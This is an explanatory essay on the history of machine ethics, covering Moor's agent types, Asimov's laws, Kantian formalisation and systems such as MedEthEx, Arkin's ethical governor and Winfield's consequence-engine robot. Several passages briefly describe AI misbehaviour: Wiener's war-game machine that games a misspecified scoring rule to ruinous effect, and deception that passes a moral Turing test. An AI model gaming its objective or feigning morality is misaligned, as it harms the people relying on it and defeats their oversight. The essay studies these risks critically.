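# How machine ethics moved from theory to specific problems to trust and risk management

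## What is machine ethics?

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines whose own behaviour is ethically acceptable. A typical question is whether a care robot should accept a patient's refusal to take medicine or try to change the patient's mind. Philosophers in the field ask whether a machine could be ethical at all, and by whose standards, while engineers try to build one. Many of them call their goal an artificial moral agent, a machine that takes moral considerations into account when it acts.

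Computer ethics is older than machine ethics and concerns how people use computers. *The History of Digital Ethics* (Müller, 2022) traces it to codes of conduct for computing professionals, such as the guidelines that the Association for Computing Machinery adopted in 1966. The name probably first appeared in a 1978 paper by Deborah Johnson. By 1985 the field had a textbook by Johnson and a much-cited founding essay by James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. Its main themes were privacy, the power that information gives and the duties of people who work with computers. For example, it covers whether a bank clerk may look up a neighbour's account, but not how the computer itself should behave. Moor also helped found machine ethics, publishing a plea for it in 2006.

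AI ethics is harder to distinguish from machine ethics. It usually covers research on harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that no one is accountable for. In *Machine Ethics* (2019), Winfield, Michael and colleagues divided the field into two branches. By far the larger one deals with how human developers, manufacturers and operators should behave so that their robots and AI systems do less harm. The smaller one, machine ethics, deals with how the systems themselves can behave ethically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* makes the same distinction between AI systems as objects, which people make and use, and AI systems as subjects.

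Some work falls on the border of machine ethics. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) gives the example of mortgage software that excludes some people on unlawful or unfair grounds. An ethicist who knows little about the code can still point out that this conflicts with equal treatment. A computer scientist can change the system's training data or the measure of fairness it has to meet. (Ratti's scheme also includes research on how AI systems and practices such as medicine or education reshape each other.) The computer scientist's work comes close to machine ethics because it changes how the system itself behaves, but the repaired software still does no moral reasoning and only has better data or a different measure of fairness to meet.

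### Moor's four kinds of agent

Whether such a repair counts as machine ethics depends on how much one requires of the machine. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. Later writers have often adopted or disputed this scheme, which comes from the 2006 paper.

An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is the robot camel jockey in Qatar, which reduced the demand for slave boys as riders just by riding camels. An implicit ethical agent is a machine that does no moral reasoning but whose design keeps it from doing harm. A cash machine, for example, checks the balance, pays out the right sum and often caps the day's withdrawals because its designers planned for error and theft.

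An explicit ethical agent represents moral principles or considerations and uses them to choose its actions. In 2007, Moor regarded such a robot as futuristic and imagined a relief robot deciding whom to help first after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina. A full ethical agent can make moral judgements across a wide range of situations and can often justify them. It also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things). The standard example is an adult human.

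The distinction between implicit and explicit agents matters most for the history of the field because it determines who does the moral reasoning and when. The designers of a cash machine do it in advance, for a few situations they can foresee. An explicit agent would have to do some of it on the spot, perhaps in a situation its designers never considered. Moor expected growing autonomy to make explicit agents necessary, and held that anyone who aims only at implicit agents is "content with too little". His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) cites armed drones flying where civilians live as one reason the subject was unavoidable. Another advantage of explicit principles is that people can check them. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) argues that an explicit agent is still not a full moral agent, so its developer or deployer has to make sure its reasoning is ethical and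 needs a way to verify it.

In 2019, Winfield and colleagues reached a different view from Moor's. They thought the step from ethical-impact to implicit agent was relatively small and the step from implicit to explicit much bigger, and they knew of no explicit ethical agent outside the laboratory. They recommended that designers make every intelligent system that could cause harm an implicit ethical agent, which Moor had called too little, and they doubted whether anyone should build explicit ones. Much of the work on AI since 2016 fits the description of implicit agents, because researchers try to make a system's behaviour acceptable without having the system reason about right and wrong.

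Not everyone draws the line in the same place, and Moor accepted that the difference is sometimes only one of degree. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object that his scheme never defines a moral agent, which leaves room to dispute whether an autopilot is an agent at all. *Immune Moral Models?* (2021) applies a stricter test from Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, under which an explicit agent must know which action is ethical and have enough autonomy to take an unethical one.

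This test nearly reverses Moor's scheme. Under it, a robot that programmers bind to a moral theory so that it cannot misbehave is an implicit agent, and a robot that learns right and wrong from experience is an explicit one. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) also classes its learning agent as explicit, but concedes that Moor would probably call it implicit.

The stricter test seems wrong, because whether a machine could misbehave is little evidence of whether it takes moral considerations into account. A robot that consults a written principle before each action does take them into account. Learning machines are harder to judge, because nobody wrote a principle into them and it may be unclear whether training put one there.

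The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions whether "machine ethics" is one consistent notion. A broad definition that requires only acceptable behaviour could include product safety, while a narrow one that requires the machine to be a genuine moral agent may have left the field with nothing to study when the entry appeared. Moor's four kinds do not resolve this problem, but writers can use them to specify which kind of machine a claim is about.

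### Three families of ethical theory

An explicit agent needs some moral content, and most candidates come from three families of ethical theory. Tolmeijer and colleagues illustrate all three with one scene in which teenagers harass an elderly man on the subway and a woman comes to his aid.

In duty-based ethics, or deontology, an act is right if it conforms to certain moral rules or duties. On this view, the woman acted well because people have a duty to help those in distress.

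Under consequence-based ethics, or consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best results, which usually means the most well-being for everyone it affects. The woman acted well because the pain and humiliation she spared the man outweigh the teenagers' amusement.

Virtue ethics starts from the character of the person who acts, and the right act is one that shows good character. The woman acted well because she showed courage and benevolence.

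The verdict is the same under each theory, but a programmer would need something different to reproduce it: a list of duties, a way to predict and add up consequences, or an account of what good character could mean in a machine. The programmer can write the theory in (the top-down approach), have the machine learn from examples or experience (bottom-up), or combine the two (hybrid).

### A written rule and a learned model

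The distinction between programming a machine's behaviour and having the machine learn it applies to much more than moral theories, as a loan application shows.

Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose debt repayments would take more than 40 per cent of their monthly income, and a programmer writes that rule as a line of code. The program refuses an applicant at 43 per cent because of that line, which a clerk can read out. The applicant can reply that the limit is too strict or that the bank has the income wrong, and a manager who agrees about the limit can change it for everyone.

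Now suppose the bank never had a written rule. Its loan officers used their judgement, and the bank has kept 20,000 old applications with the officers' decisions. It turns to machine learning, a family of methods that set a system's behaviour by fitting it to data or rewards instead of writing out its rules. A simple version starts from a formula:

score = (a × income) + (b × debt) + (c × years in present job) + …

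The letters a, b and c stand for weights, which can be positive or negative. A program adjusts the weights repeatedly until, as nearly as possible, the people whom the officers approved get high scores and the people whom they refused get low ones. Then a new applicant scores below the cut-off and is refused. The only reason on file is that the sum was low, and it was low because officers in the past tended to refuse people with similar records. Nobody at the bank chose the weights. Many models are far more complicated than this one and have no short formula to read.

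Neither method is safe in itself. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe written rules that went badly wrong. One American system for deciding who should get a caregiver had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one person had none because the person was an amputee. Programmers can also mistranslate a policy or fill its gaps with their own choices. But someone can find these faults in the rule or the code.

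Learned models fail in other ways. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say they can be both too similar to human decision makers and too different from them. If the officers were prejudiced, the model is likely to reproduce the prejudice while appearing objective. It can also match their decisions by using criteria that no officer would defend. Essay-marking software, for example, may closely match teachers' marks by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, though long words don't show that an argument is sound. The bank could train its model on records of who repaid instead of who was approved. The model would then no longer copy the officers directly, but much would depend on whether repayment is the right thing to predict.

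This difference matters for machine ethics because it changes what a designer can promise. An implicit ethical agent is safe because its designers foresaw the dangerous situations and wrote in the right response. The designers of a learned model choose the data, the target and the fitting method, but they may not foresee the behaviour that results. So they often put guardrails around the model, which are limits or checks that do not depend on the system judging well, such as hard rules, output filters, human review or monitoring. The bank might block any loan above a fixed sum, have a person look at every refusal, and compare refusal rates between groups each month.

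How much of this is worthwhile depends on the stakes. A high-risk application is a use in which errors can seriously damage health, safety, liberty or livelihood, and some laws list such uses. Software that recommends prison sentences or determines welfare payments fits this definition, but software that recommends films ordinarily does not, even if both use the same learning method.

### The three-stage account

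One account divides the history of machine ethics into three stages. From about 2000 to 2015, researchers worked on theory, asking which moral principles a machine should follow and how to represent them. From about 2016, they turned to specific problems in systems already in use, such as bias and opacity. From about 2019, the aim became trust and risk management. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and developers had to show that their systems deserved it. Risk management means repeatedly identifying possible harms, estimating their likelihood and severity, reducing them, and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

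These dates are rough, but each is supported by events. In 2005 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on machine ethics, with papers that included one on Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, one on implementing two ethical theories and one on a mobile robot based on utilitarianism. According to Winfield and colleagues, public interest surged after 2016 and a niche concern became an international debate, with seven sets of ethical principles for AI appearing in 2017 alone. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Union set out seven requirements for "trustworthy AI".

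Recent papers cover parts of this history, and their accounts do not fully agree. *e-person Architecture and Framework for Human-AI Co-adventure Relationship* (2025) reports a shift from early discussions of moral agency to fairness, transparency and algorithmic bias. But it associates the 2010s with the risks of superintelligence and relations between humans and machines, and places the practical turn in the 2020s. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) describes a move from broad principles to structured methods for high-risk applications, with scandals over hiring software and facial recognition in between. Its account starts with transparency, fairness and accountability, and does not include machines that reason about ethics.

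The three-stage account treats the second of these two histories as a continuation of the first, and this is its weakest point. Machine ethics may have developed into the later work, or it may have remained a small field, much as before, while a far larger one grew up beside it. The third stage may not be a separate period either. In 2016, when the second stage is supposed to begin, the British Standards Institution published a guide to the ethical design of robots that included a method of ethical risk assessment.

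If the account is right, work on explicit ethical agents should have declined after 2016, and researchers working on bias and risk should have taken up its questions or at least given reasons for dropping them. Researchers could test the first prediction by counting publications, but they would have to count machine ethics separately from AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), for example, lists machine ethics as a keyword within AI ethics.

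## What did the early theorists propose?

The three-stage account dates the theoretical work from about 2000, but one of the field's central problems appeared in print forty years earlier.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the popular belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them. Automation was then spreading quickly. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 within ten years.

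Wiener's evidence came from an IBM program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing program gives numerical weights to such things as the pieces gained and their mobility, then picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews its past games from time to time, calculates which weights would have best fitted the wins, and uses those weights from then on. The bank's loan model was fitted in the same way, but to loan officers' decisions instead of won games. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, the IBM program could beat the person who wrote it.

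A machine like this can also work much faster than people can follow. They may not understand what it is doing until it has finished, so they wouldn't know when to switch it off. This is dangerous if the machine's goal only roughly matches what its owners want. Wiener imagined a learning machine in charge of a nuclear arsenal. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games with a scoring rule. If the rule did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while destroying the country. Wiener compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He concluded that people who cannot step in quickly enough must make certain that the goal they give the machine is what they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

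*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) presents this as an early statement of the alignment problem, the problem of giving AI systems objectives that match human values. Later arguments about superintelligence also build on it. It is not quite machine ethics, though, because Wiener left it to people to get the purpose right and did not suggest that the machine should reason about right and wrong.

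Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main passage, which begins "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic". Samuel argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules.

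Samuel was probably right that machines have no will, but Wiener's argument does not depend on their having one. The war-game machine is dangerous because it follows its scoring rule, and its ruinous policy would be the kind of subsidiary intention that Samuel described. Samuel's own program is an example, since he wrote the procedure for adjusting the weights but did not choose the resulting weights. His reply is stronger as a claim about responsibility, that if people give a machine its aims, they are also to blame for what it does. Samuel (1981) kept to this view in draft comments on Wiener's work, calling the fears "largely unjustified" and objecting to "flaying the computer for man's failings".

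### Asimov's three laws

Most people's idea of an ethical machine came from fiction. In 1942 Isaac Asimov introduced three laws of robotics. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. Many of Asimov's plots depend on the laws failing, and the laws are inadequate as a specification for at least two reasons.

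One problem is that "harm" needs interpreting. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) gives the case of a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient. A plain rule against causing harm forbids the operation until somebody writes in an exception, and nobody can list every exception in advance. In Asimov's story "Liar!", a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm and so tells people whatever they want to hear.

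Asimov's laws can also conflict. Their order of priority settles a clash between two laws, but not a clash within one. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) imagined a driverless train that must run towards either five railway workers or a child. The first law forbids both options, because turning towards the child would injure a human being and staying on course would allow five to come to harm through inaction. The second law has the same problem when two people give opposite orders.

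The second law also faces a moral objection, because it would make a slave of a robot as intelligent as Andrew, the hero of Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man". Wiener had noticed that slavery has a practical problem too, since slaveholders want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and nobody can be completely both.

*The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)* (1994), by the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, narrowed Asimov's first law so that software agents could follow it. These agents plan and carry out tasks on a computer. An agent told to free some disk space, for example, might delete files that its owner has never backed up. Weld and Etzioni let the user list conditions that the agent must not disturb, and others that it may disturb only if it restores them afterwards. The planning program then rejects any plan that breaks these limits. This leaves out most of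 Asimov's law, because the user has to say what counts as harm and the agent has no duty to prevent harm that comes from elsewhere. The result is close to a guardrail, and it dates from well before the period in which the three-stage account places such practical work.

### How the field formed

The name "machine ethics" seems to come from the science writer Mitchell Waldrop, whose *A Question of Responsibility* (1987) pointed out that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it. Waldrop concluded that people should think explicitly about what those values are, and that perhaps they needed "a theory and practice of machine ethics".

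The philosopher Peter Danielson was among the first to experiment. *Artificial Morality* (1992) used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Danielson wrote small programs that could inspect one another's decision rules before choosing a move. Programs that always cooperated did badly because others cheated them. Programs that cooperated only with those that would cooperate in return did better. A third kind did better still by cooperating when that was the only way to get cooperation back and cheating programs that cooperated unconditionally. This supports the idea that some moral restraint is advantageous, but the most successful programs exploited unconditional cooperators, which few people would call virtuous. The experiment also assumed that agents can read each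 other's rules, which real agents can seldom do.

Colin Allen, a philosopher who had mostly studied animal minds, began with the more technical question of whether a computer could work out which actions are right under Kant's or Bentham's ethics. He recruited the ethicist Gary Varner, and they published *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* with Jason Zinser in 2000.

Much of the early debate concerned what a machine must have to be a moral agent. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set the requirements low in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They defined an agent as something that interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mind, intentions or feelings. People could then treat a program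 as the source of some evil, and alter or remove it, without blaming it. The drawback is that this definition counts many things as moral agents that most people would call faulty products.

Allen, Wendell Wallach and Iva Smit disagreed about whether a computer could have a mind, and they set that question aside to aim only at machines that act "as if" they were moral agents. They were motivated by an engineering problem. Hundreds of people in different companies may contribute parts to one system, and perhaps none of them can predict how the whole will behave in a new situation. A machine that causes harm unknowingly is no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but people are still hurt. Allen and colleagues therefore wanted machines that could recognise possible harms and choose accordingly.

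One of their examples suggests a different remedy, which is to give a person the power to overrule the computer. Allen once drove from Texas to California and, almost 2,000 miles from home, tried to buy fuel with a credit card not yet used on the trip. The company's computer treated the purchase as suspicious and blocked the card. Allen telephoned the company, and an employee removed the block. The authors asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation, which is one of the specific problems that are supposed to have arrived ten years later. They accepted the remedy in principle, writing that if artificial moral agents proved too hard to build or manage, the answer was more human intervention.

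By then the field had held its first large meeting, the 2005 symposium. Anderson and Anderson (2007) wrote in *The status of machine ethics* that its purpose was to bring computer scientists and philosophers together to clarify what the new field was. AAAI's contents list has nineteen contributions, on subjects ranging from the mechanisation of deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) to the legal status of nonbiological machines. A few reported working programs, including a neural network that evaluated ethical decisions.

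*Moral machines* (Wallach and Allen, 2009) is the field's best-known book. It places machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations. Yale Scientific explains that when both are low, designers can foresee the possible situations and program the right behaviour directly. When both rise, designers can no longer predict what will happen, and the machine needs what Wallach and Allen called functional morality, the ability to make moral judgements without direct instructions from people.

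Neither Wallach nor Allen thought the field had got very far. Wallach's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, published in Philosophy Now, described the work to date as philosophical reflections "peppered with a few experiments". In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) thought that machines able to follow moral principles, let alone understand them, were still a long way off.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

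In *Artificial morality* (2005), Allen, Smit and Wallach classified the possible designs as top-down, bottom-up or hybrid, and most later surveys start from their scheme.

Top-down designers have to turn a moral theory into a procedure, and their main difficulty is that moral theories were not written to be computed. A utilitarian machine would have to add up the effects of each option on everyone, and those effects have no obvious end. A machine with several rules, like Asimov's robots, needs a way to interpret them and settle conflicts between them. People manage with rough calculations, so a rough procedure might be good enough for a machine. But someone then has to decide which consequences the machine may ignore, a moral decision that the theory may not settle.

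Besides examples, a bottom-up designer can use rewards or a process like natural selection. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that one might educate a computer as one educates a child. Deciding what to reward is difficult because the designer needs a standard of good behaviour before the machine has learned one. If that standard is slightly wrong, the machine may learn a policy like the one in Wiener's war game. A small change in the input can also produce unexpected behaviour. Olson also objects that facts about what people do cannot by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. A designer could use people's considered judgements instead of their conduct, but someone would still have to choose whose judgements to use.

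Hybrid designs, which combine written rules with learning from experience, may be the most promising, since children also learn in both ways. But the two parts work differently, so the designer must decide in advance which takes precedence when a rule forbids an action that the learned part favours. The rule may also depend on the learned part for its facts. For example, a rule against harming people won't prevent harm that the learned part fails to recognise.

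### A machine that applies Kant's test

Immanuel Kant's ethics looks like one of the best candidates for a top-down design. Kant held that one should act only on a maxim that one can at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is a person's own principle of action, such as "I will do this for that purpose". It passes the test if one can will everyone to act on it without contradiction, whether or not one would like them to. This test seems to suit a computer because it needs no list of forbidden acts. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) wrote that theories like this offer "a computational structure for judgment", and would accept an imitation of ethical deliberation, since many humans may do no better.

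Powers suggested three kinds of logic for formalising this test but did not work out any in detail, so *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) still called the task an open problem. The first full attempts came much later. Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) added the test to a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks proofs, in about 100 lines of code. Olson built a new logic for the test.

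Olson adapts one of Kant's examples to show what the machine has to do. Karli wants money to travel and considers borrowing it from her friend Jan by falsely promising to repay it.

1. The machine needs the maxim in a standard form: Karli will make Jan a false promise in order to have money for travel.
2. It replaces the names with variables to produce a universal law: ∀x [Wills(x, HasMoney(x)) → ∃y FalsePromise(x, y)]. In words, everyone who wants money for travel makes a false promise to somebody.
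3. It needs three background facts. Someone else wants money for travel too. A promise to repay brings in money only if the lender believes it. And lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.
4. It works out what would follow if the law held. At least one other person makes a false promise, so lenders believe no promises, so Karli's promise gets her no money.
5. It compares this with Karli's plan, which takes for granted that the promise will get her the money. The two contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

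None of the three facts is a moral rule, which is an achievement. The method also accounts for purpose. Cutting Jan with a knife to get a job fails the test, but cutting her in an operation she has agreed to passes without a special exception for surgeons.

The procedure fails in several places, starting with the background facts. *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers's paper for the 2005 symposium, warned that a bare consistency test might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. To forbid others, the machine needs to know how the world works, and simple logic is poorly suited to expressing such knowledge. The third fact about promises is false as written, because people still believe promises even though some borrowers lie. If the machine also knew of a single false promise, it could derive that nobody believes any promise to repay, and it would then forbid honest promises too. Olson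 accepts that promising survives occasional abuse and that the logic needs terms such as "few" and "most". Powers suggested, among other things, non-monotonic logic, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. This is closer to how people reason about promises, but someone still has to supply the facts and their exceptions.

The meaning of "contradiction" is also unclear. On one reading, a maxim fails if the action would become impossible once everyone acted on it. This condemns false promises, since promising would die out, but not killing, which stays possible however many people do it. Singh and Olson both use another reading, on which a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted on it. This condemns murdering a rival for a job, because the murderer would not be safe in a world where everyone did the same. But it also seems to forbid harmless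 plans, such as Karli's plan to visit a museum on Tuesday mornings to avoid the crowds. If everyone who disliked crowds did the same, Tuesday mornings would be crowded and the plan would fail.

The most serious difficulty is that someone must describe the action before the machine can test it. Singh gives the example of a maxim to lie for easy money whenever one's name is John Doe. It passes the test because too few people have that name for their lies to destroy anyone's trust. To exclude the name as morally irrelevant, the machine would already need criteria for which circumstances are relevant. Olson therefore leaves circumstances out of the maxim, but describing the act raises the same problem. The same act could truthfully be described as "murdering Jan", which fails the test, or as "destroying a collection of cells", which might pass.

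Singh's results depend heavily on how actions are described. The system can prove that lying is wrong and joking is permissible because Singh defined a lie as a falsehood whose purpose requires someone to believe it, and a joke as one whose purpose does not. The proofs are sound and a person can inspect them, which is an advantage over a learned model, but most of the moral insight went into the definitions. In *Kantian deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) proposes that transformer models, the kind of network behind today's language models, could form maxims that include the morally important facts. This would make the Kantian machine a hybrid in which the transformer, the part that is most difficult to inspect, handles the hardest step, forming the maxims.

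### The moral Turing test

Even if someone built such a machine, it would be hard to know whether it had succeeded, because people disagree about which moral theory is correct. In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a moral Turing test, which doesn't require people to agree on a theory first. In Turing's original test, a judge holds a typed conversation with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the moral version, the conversation is about morality, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably identify it.

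The three authors saw problems with their proposal. Someone who is good at giving reasons can do well in a conversation about ethics and still behave badly. A machine could also fail by behaving noticeably better than people do. So they considered a second version, in which the judge reads descriptions of what a person and a machine did and says which of them acted less morally. The machine passes if the judge does not pick it more often than the person. This sets the standard at ordinary human conduct, which may be too low for a machine that makes decisions about many people. It also lets a machine make up for an occasional terrible act with many decent ones.

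Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected to the whole approach in *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016). A test of imitation rewards a machine for seeming moral, so a designer can pass it through deception, and a pass reveals little about how the machine will behave in situations the judge never raised. They argued that designers should instead make a system's reasoning open to inspection and verify it. This seems right, at least for machines that can do serious damage. The test measures whether answers are acceptable, but people need such a machine to have moral competence, meaning the ability to recognise morally relevant facts, weigh them and act accordingly for the right reasons. But written principles are much easier to inspect than learned weights, so Arnold and Scheutz's standard is hardest to meet for the machines that are best at conversation.

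## What was built, and how well did it work?

Arnold and Scheutz wanted people to be able to inspect a machine's moral reasoning, and some of the machines researchers built allow this. Michael and Susan Anderson's medical adviser learned a readable principle from cases judged by experts. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor compared a weapon system's proposed actions with written constraints, and Alan Winfield's robot simulated the result of each action it could take next.

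### The Andersons' medical adviser

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe starting with utilitarianism because it already looks like arithmetic. Their program Jeremy asked the user how much pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person, on a scale from +2 to −2, and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). It multiplied the two numbers for each person, added the results and recommended the action with the highest total. The sums were easy, but utilitarianism can permit killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject.

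The team then turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties and that any of them can give way to a stronger one. Ross offered no method beyond intuition for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case. The Andersons hoped a machine could find such a method.

MedEthEx, a medical adviser, deals with a single dilemma in which a patient has refused a treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a whole-number score, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction, on each of three duties: preventing harm, improving the patient's quality of life and respecting the patient's autonomy.

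Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because of a long-standing religious belief, and will probably die without it. The scores are:

| | Preventing harm | Quality of life | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Difference (accept minus try again) | −4 | −4 | +3 |

The +2 for autonomy means that the worker follows the patient's wishes and believes the decision is fully autonomous. A decision is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is free enough of outside pressure and of things like pain or irrational fear.

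If the program simply added up the differences, accepting would lose by five points. Instead it uses a learned principle with four clauses, and one action is preferable to another if the differences satisfy any of them:

1. Autonomy is at least +3, whatever the other two are.
2. Harm is at least −1, quality of life at least −3 and autonomy at least −1.
3. Harm is at least +1 and autonomy at least −2, whatever quality of life is.
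4. Quality of life is at least +3 and autonomy at least −2, whatever harm is.

The religious refusal satisfies the first clause, so the worker should accept it. The program also runs the comparison in reverse. Trying again has differences of +4, +4 and −3, which satisfy no clause because none allows a drop of three in autonomy.

Suppose the same patient refuses because of a false rumour about the drug. The decision is no longer fully autonomous, so accepting it scores only +1 for autonomy. The differences in favour of trying again become +4, +4 and −2. These satisfy the third and fourth clauses, so the recommendation changes to trying again. Under the rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any preventable harm or to a severe loss of quality of life.

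MedEthEx learned this principle by inductive logic programming, a method that searches for general rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The team gave it four cases with the right answers as positive examples and reversed each answer to make four negative ones. The religious refusal was one of the four cases. In another, a man with incurable cancer was convinced that he was healthy and refused chemotherapy that would have given him a few more months. The right answer in that case was to try again. The dilemma has only 18 possible cases (three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy), and the principle also covered the 14 that the program had not seen.

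This was an achievement, because the principle is short enough for a doctor to read and dispute. But the answers treated as correct came from two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the team's own ethicist. The result shows that a program can summarise their judgements, but it provides little evidence about whether those judgements are correct.

People must also score each case before the program starts, and this is much of the difficulty. Somebody has to decide whether a refusal is fully autonomous, and a one-point change in that score can reverse the advice. Nallur (2020) retells the antibiotic case without the religious belief in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*. In that version the patient may not foresee the consequences, so the right course is to try again. Nallur adds that MedEthEx was a proof of concept and that nobody tested it with users in a real setting.

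The Andersons started with an adviser because people could supply the facts and would still make the decision. The next system, EthEl, acted on its own. It reminded patients to take their medicine and used the same principle to decide when to report a refusal. A doctor entered how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours it would take for that harm to occur. The scores changed as time passed, until the principle favoured contacting the doctor.

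A later system, GenEth, had a somewhat better test. The Andersons showed five ethicists its decisions in several areas and asked whether they would have chosen the same. Winfield and colleagues report agreement of 75 to 100 per cent. The ethicists disagreed most about whether to accept a patient's refusal, the dilemma MedEthEx was meant to settle.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, an American roboticist, wanted armed robots to obey the laws of war and their rules of engagement. The ethical governor is a separate component between the robot's decision to act and the action itself. It works in three steps:

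1. The robot's ordinary control system turns what its sensors detect into a proposed response, such as firing at a vehicle.
2. The governor compares the proposal with a set of constraints, each of which describes something that must not happen.
3. If the proposal breaks no constraint, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise the governor blocks it and can report which constraint was the obstacle.

This is a guardrail because it does not depend on the rest of the system making good decisions. People can also examine the constraints without understanding how the robot picks its targets. But some constraints are much easier to check than others.

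A drone might propose to fire at a truck parked near a hospital. It needs only a map and its own position to apply a rule against firing within 500 metres of a hospital. A rule against firing at civilians is harder to apply because the drone has to recognise a civilian. The laws of war also require the harm to be proportionate to the military objective, so something or someone has to weigh the people who may die against the value of destroying the truck. According to Nallur, no known ethical governor could make that assessment. The governor is therefore most reliable for the rules that need the least moral judgement.

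Winfield and colleagues describe Arkin's governor as the earliest practical proposal of its kind, but say he did not test it on real robots. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) describe his work as based on simulation. Shim, Arkin and Pettinatti later built a governor for a real robot that sat with a patient and a health adviser. The governor was built to detect when the patient raised their voice or stood up to leave, and when the adviser asked the patient to take a medicine. The robot intervened with speech and gestures. In one of the four test scenes, it could warn the adviser that the patient had reacted badly to the medicine before.

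### Winfield's robot

Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, gave a robot a simulation of itself and its surroundings. The robot lists its possible next actions, runs each in the simulation and checks how dangerous the outcome is. The robot then rules out the unsafe actions and lets its usual controller choose among the others, as Robohub's *ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges* explains. Winfield calls the simulating part a consequence engine, and made the safe robot minimally ethical by adding a rule that protecting a person takes priority over everything else, including the robot's own safety.

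In the trials, a second robot stood in for the person. The magazine Elektor describes a typical situation in which the second robot is heading for a hole. The simulation predicts that the first robot will reach its own destination if it moves ahead to the left, and will block the second robot's path if it moves ahead to the right, so the ethical rule makes it go right. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) showed that the first robot would sometimes put itself at risk in this way to keep the second from harm.

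The results were much worse when two robots headed for the hole at once. The ethical robot saved neither in 14 of 33 runs, and at least one in the other 19. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, described one failure as having "really great dithering". The robot probably dithered because it kept rerunning its simulations and choosing again, so a small change in position could send it back towards the robot it had just left. If so, the fault had little to do with moral theory, since saving one is better than saving neither under almost any theory. A rule to finish one rescue before starting another might have fixed most of the problem.

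This robot appeared to follow Asimov's first and third laws, but in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) Winfield answered the question with "not very". The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper had advised the team that the robot could take account of an action's consequences, which are one kind of moral consideration, but could not choose the right action all things considered. It also could not justify its choices afterwards. Winfield still classed it as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, because it evaluates the consequences of each action and applies its ethical rule to them.

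Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield later built a version with humanoid robots and all three of Asimov's laws. Breaking the first law carried the largest penalty in the robot's calculations, and breaking the third law the smallest. In one experiment, a robot predicted which of two buttons a person was about to press and waved its arms if it was the wrong one. Nallur considers this design extremely fragile, since a single typing error in the penalties could reverse the robot's priorities. (Vanderelst and Winfield themselves showed that a trivial change could turn an ethical robot into a harmful one.)

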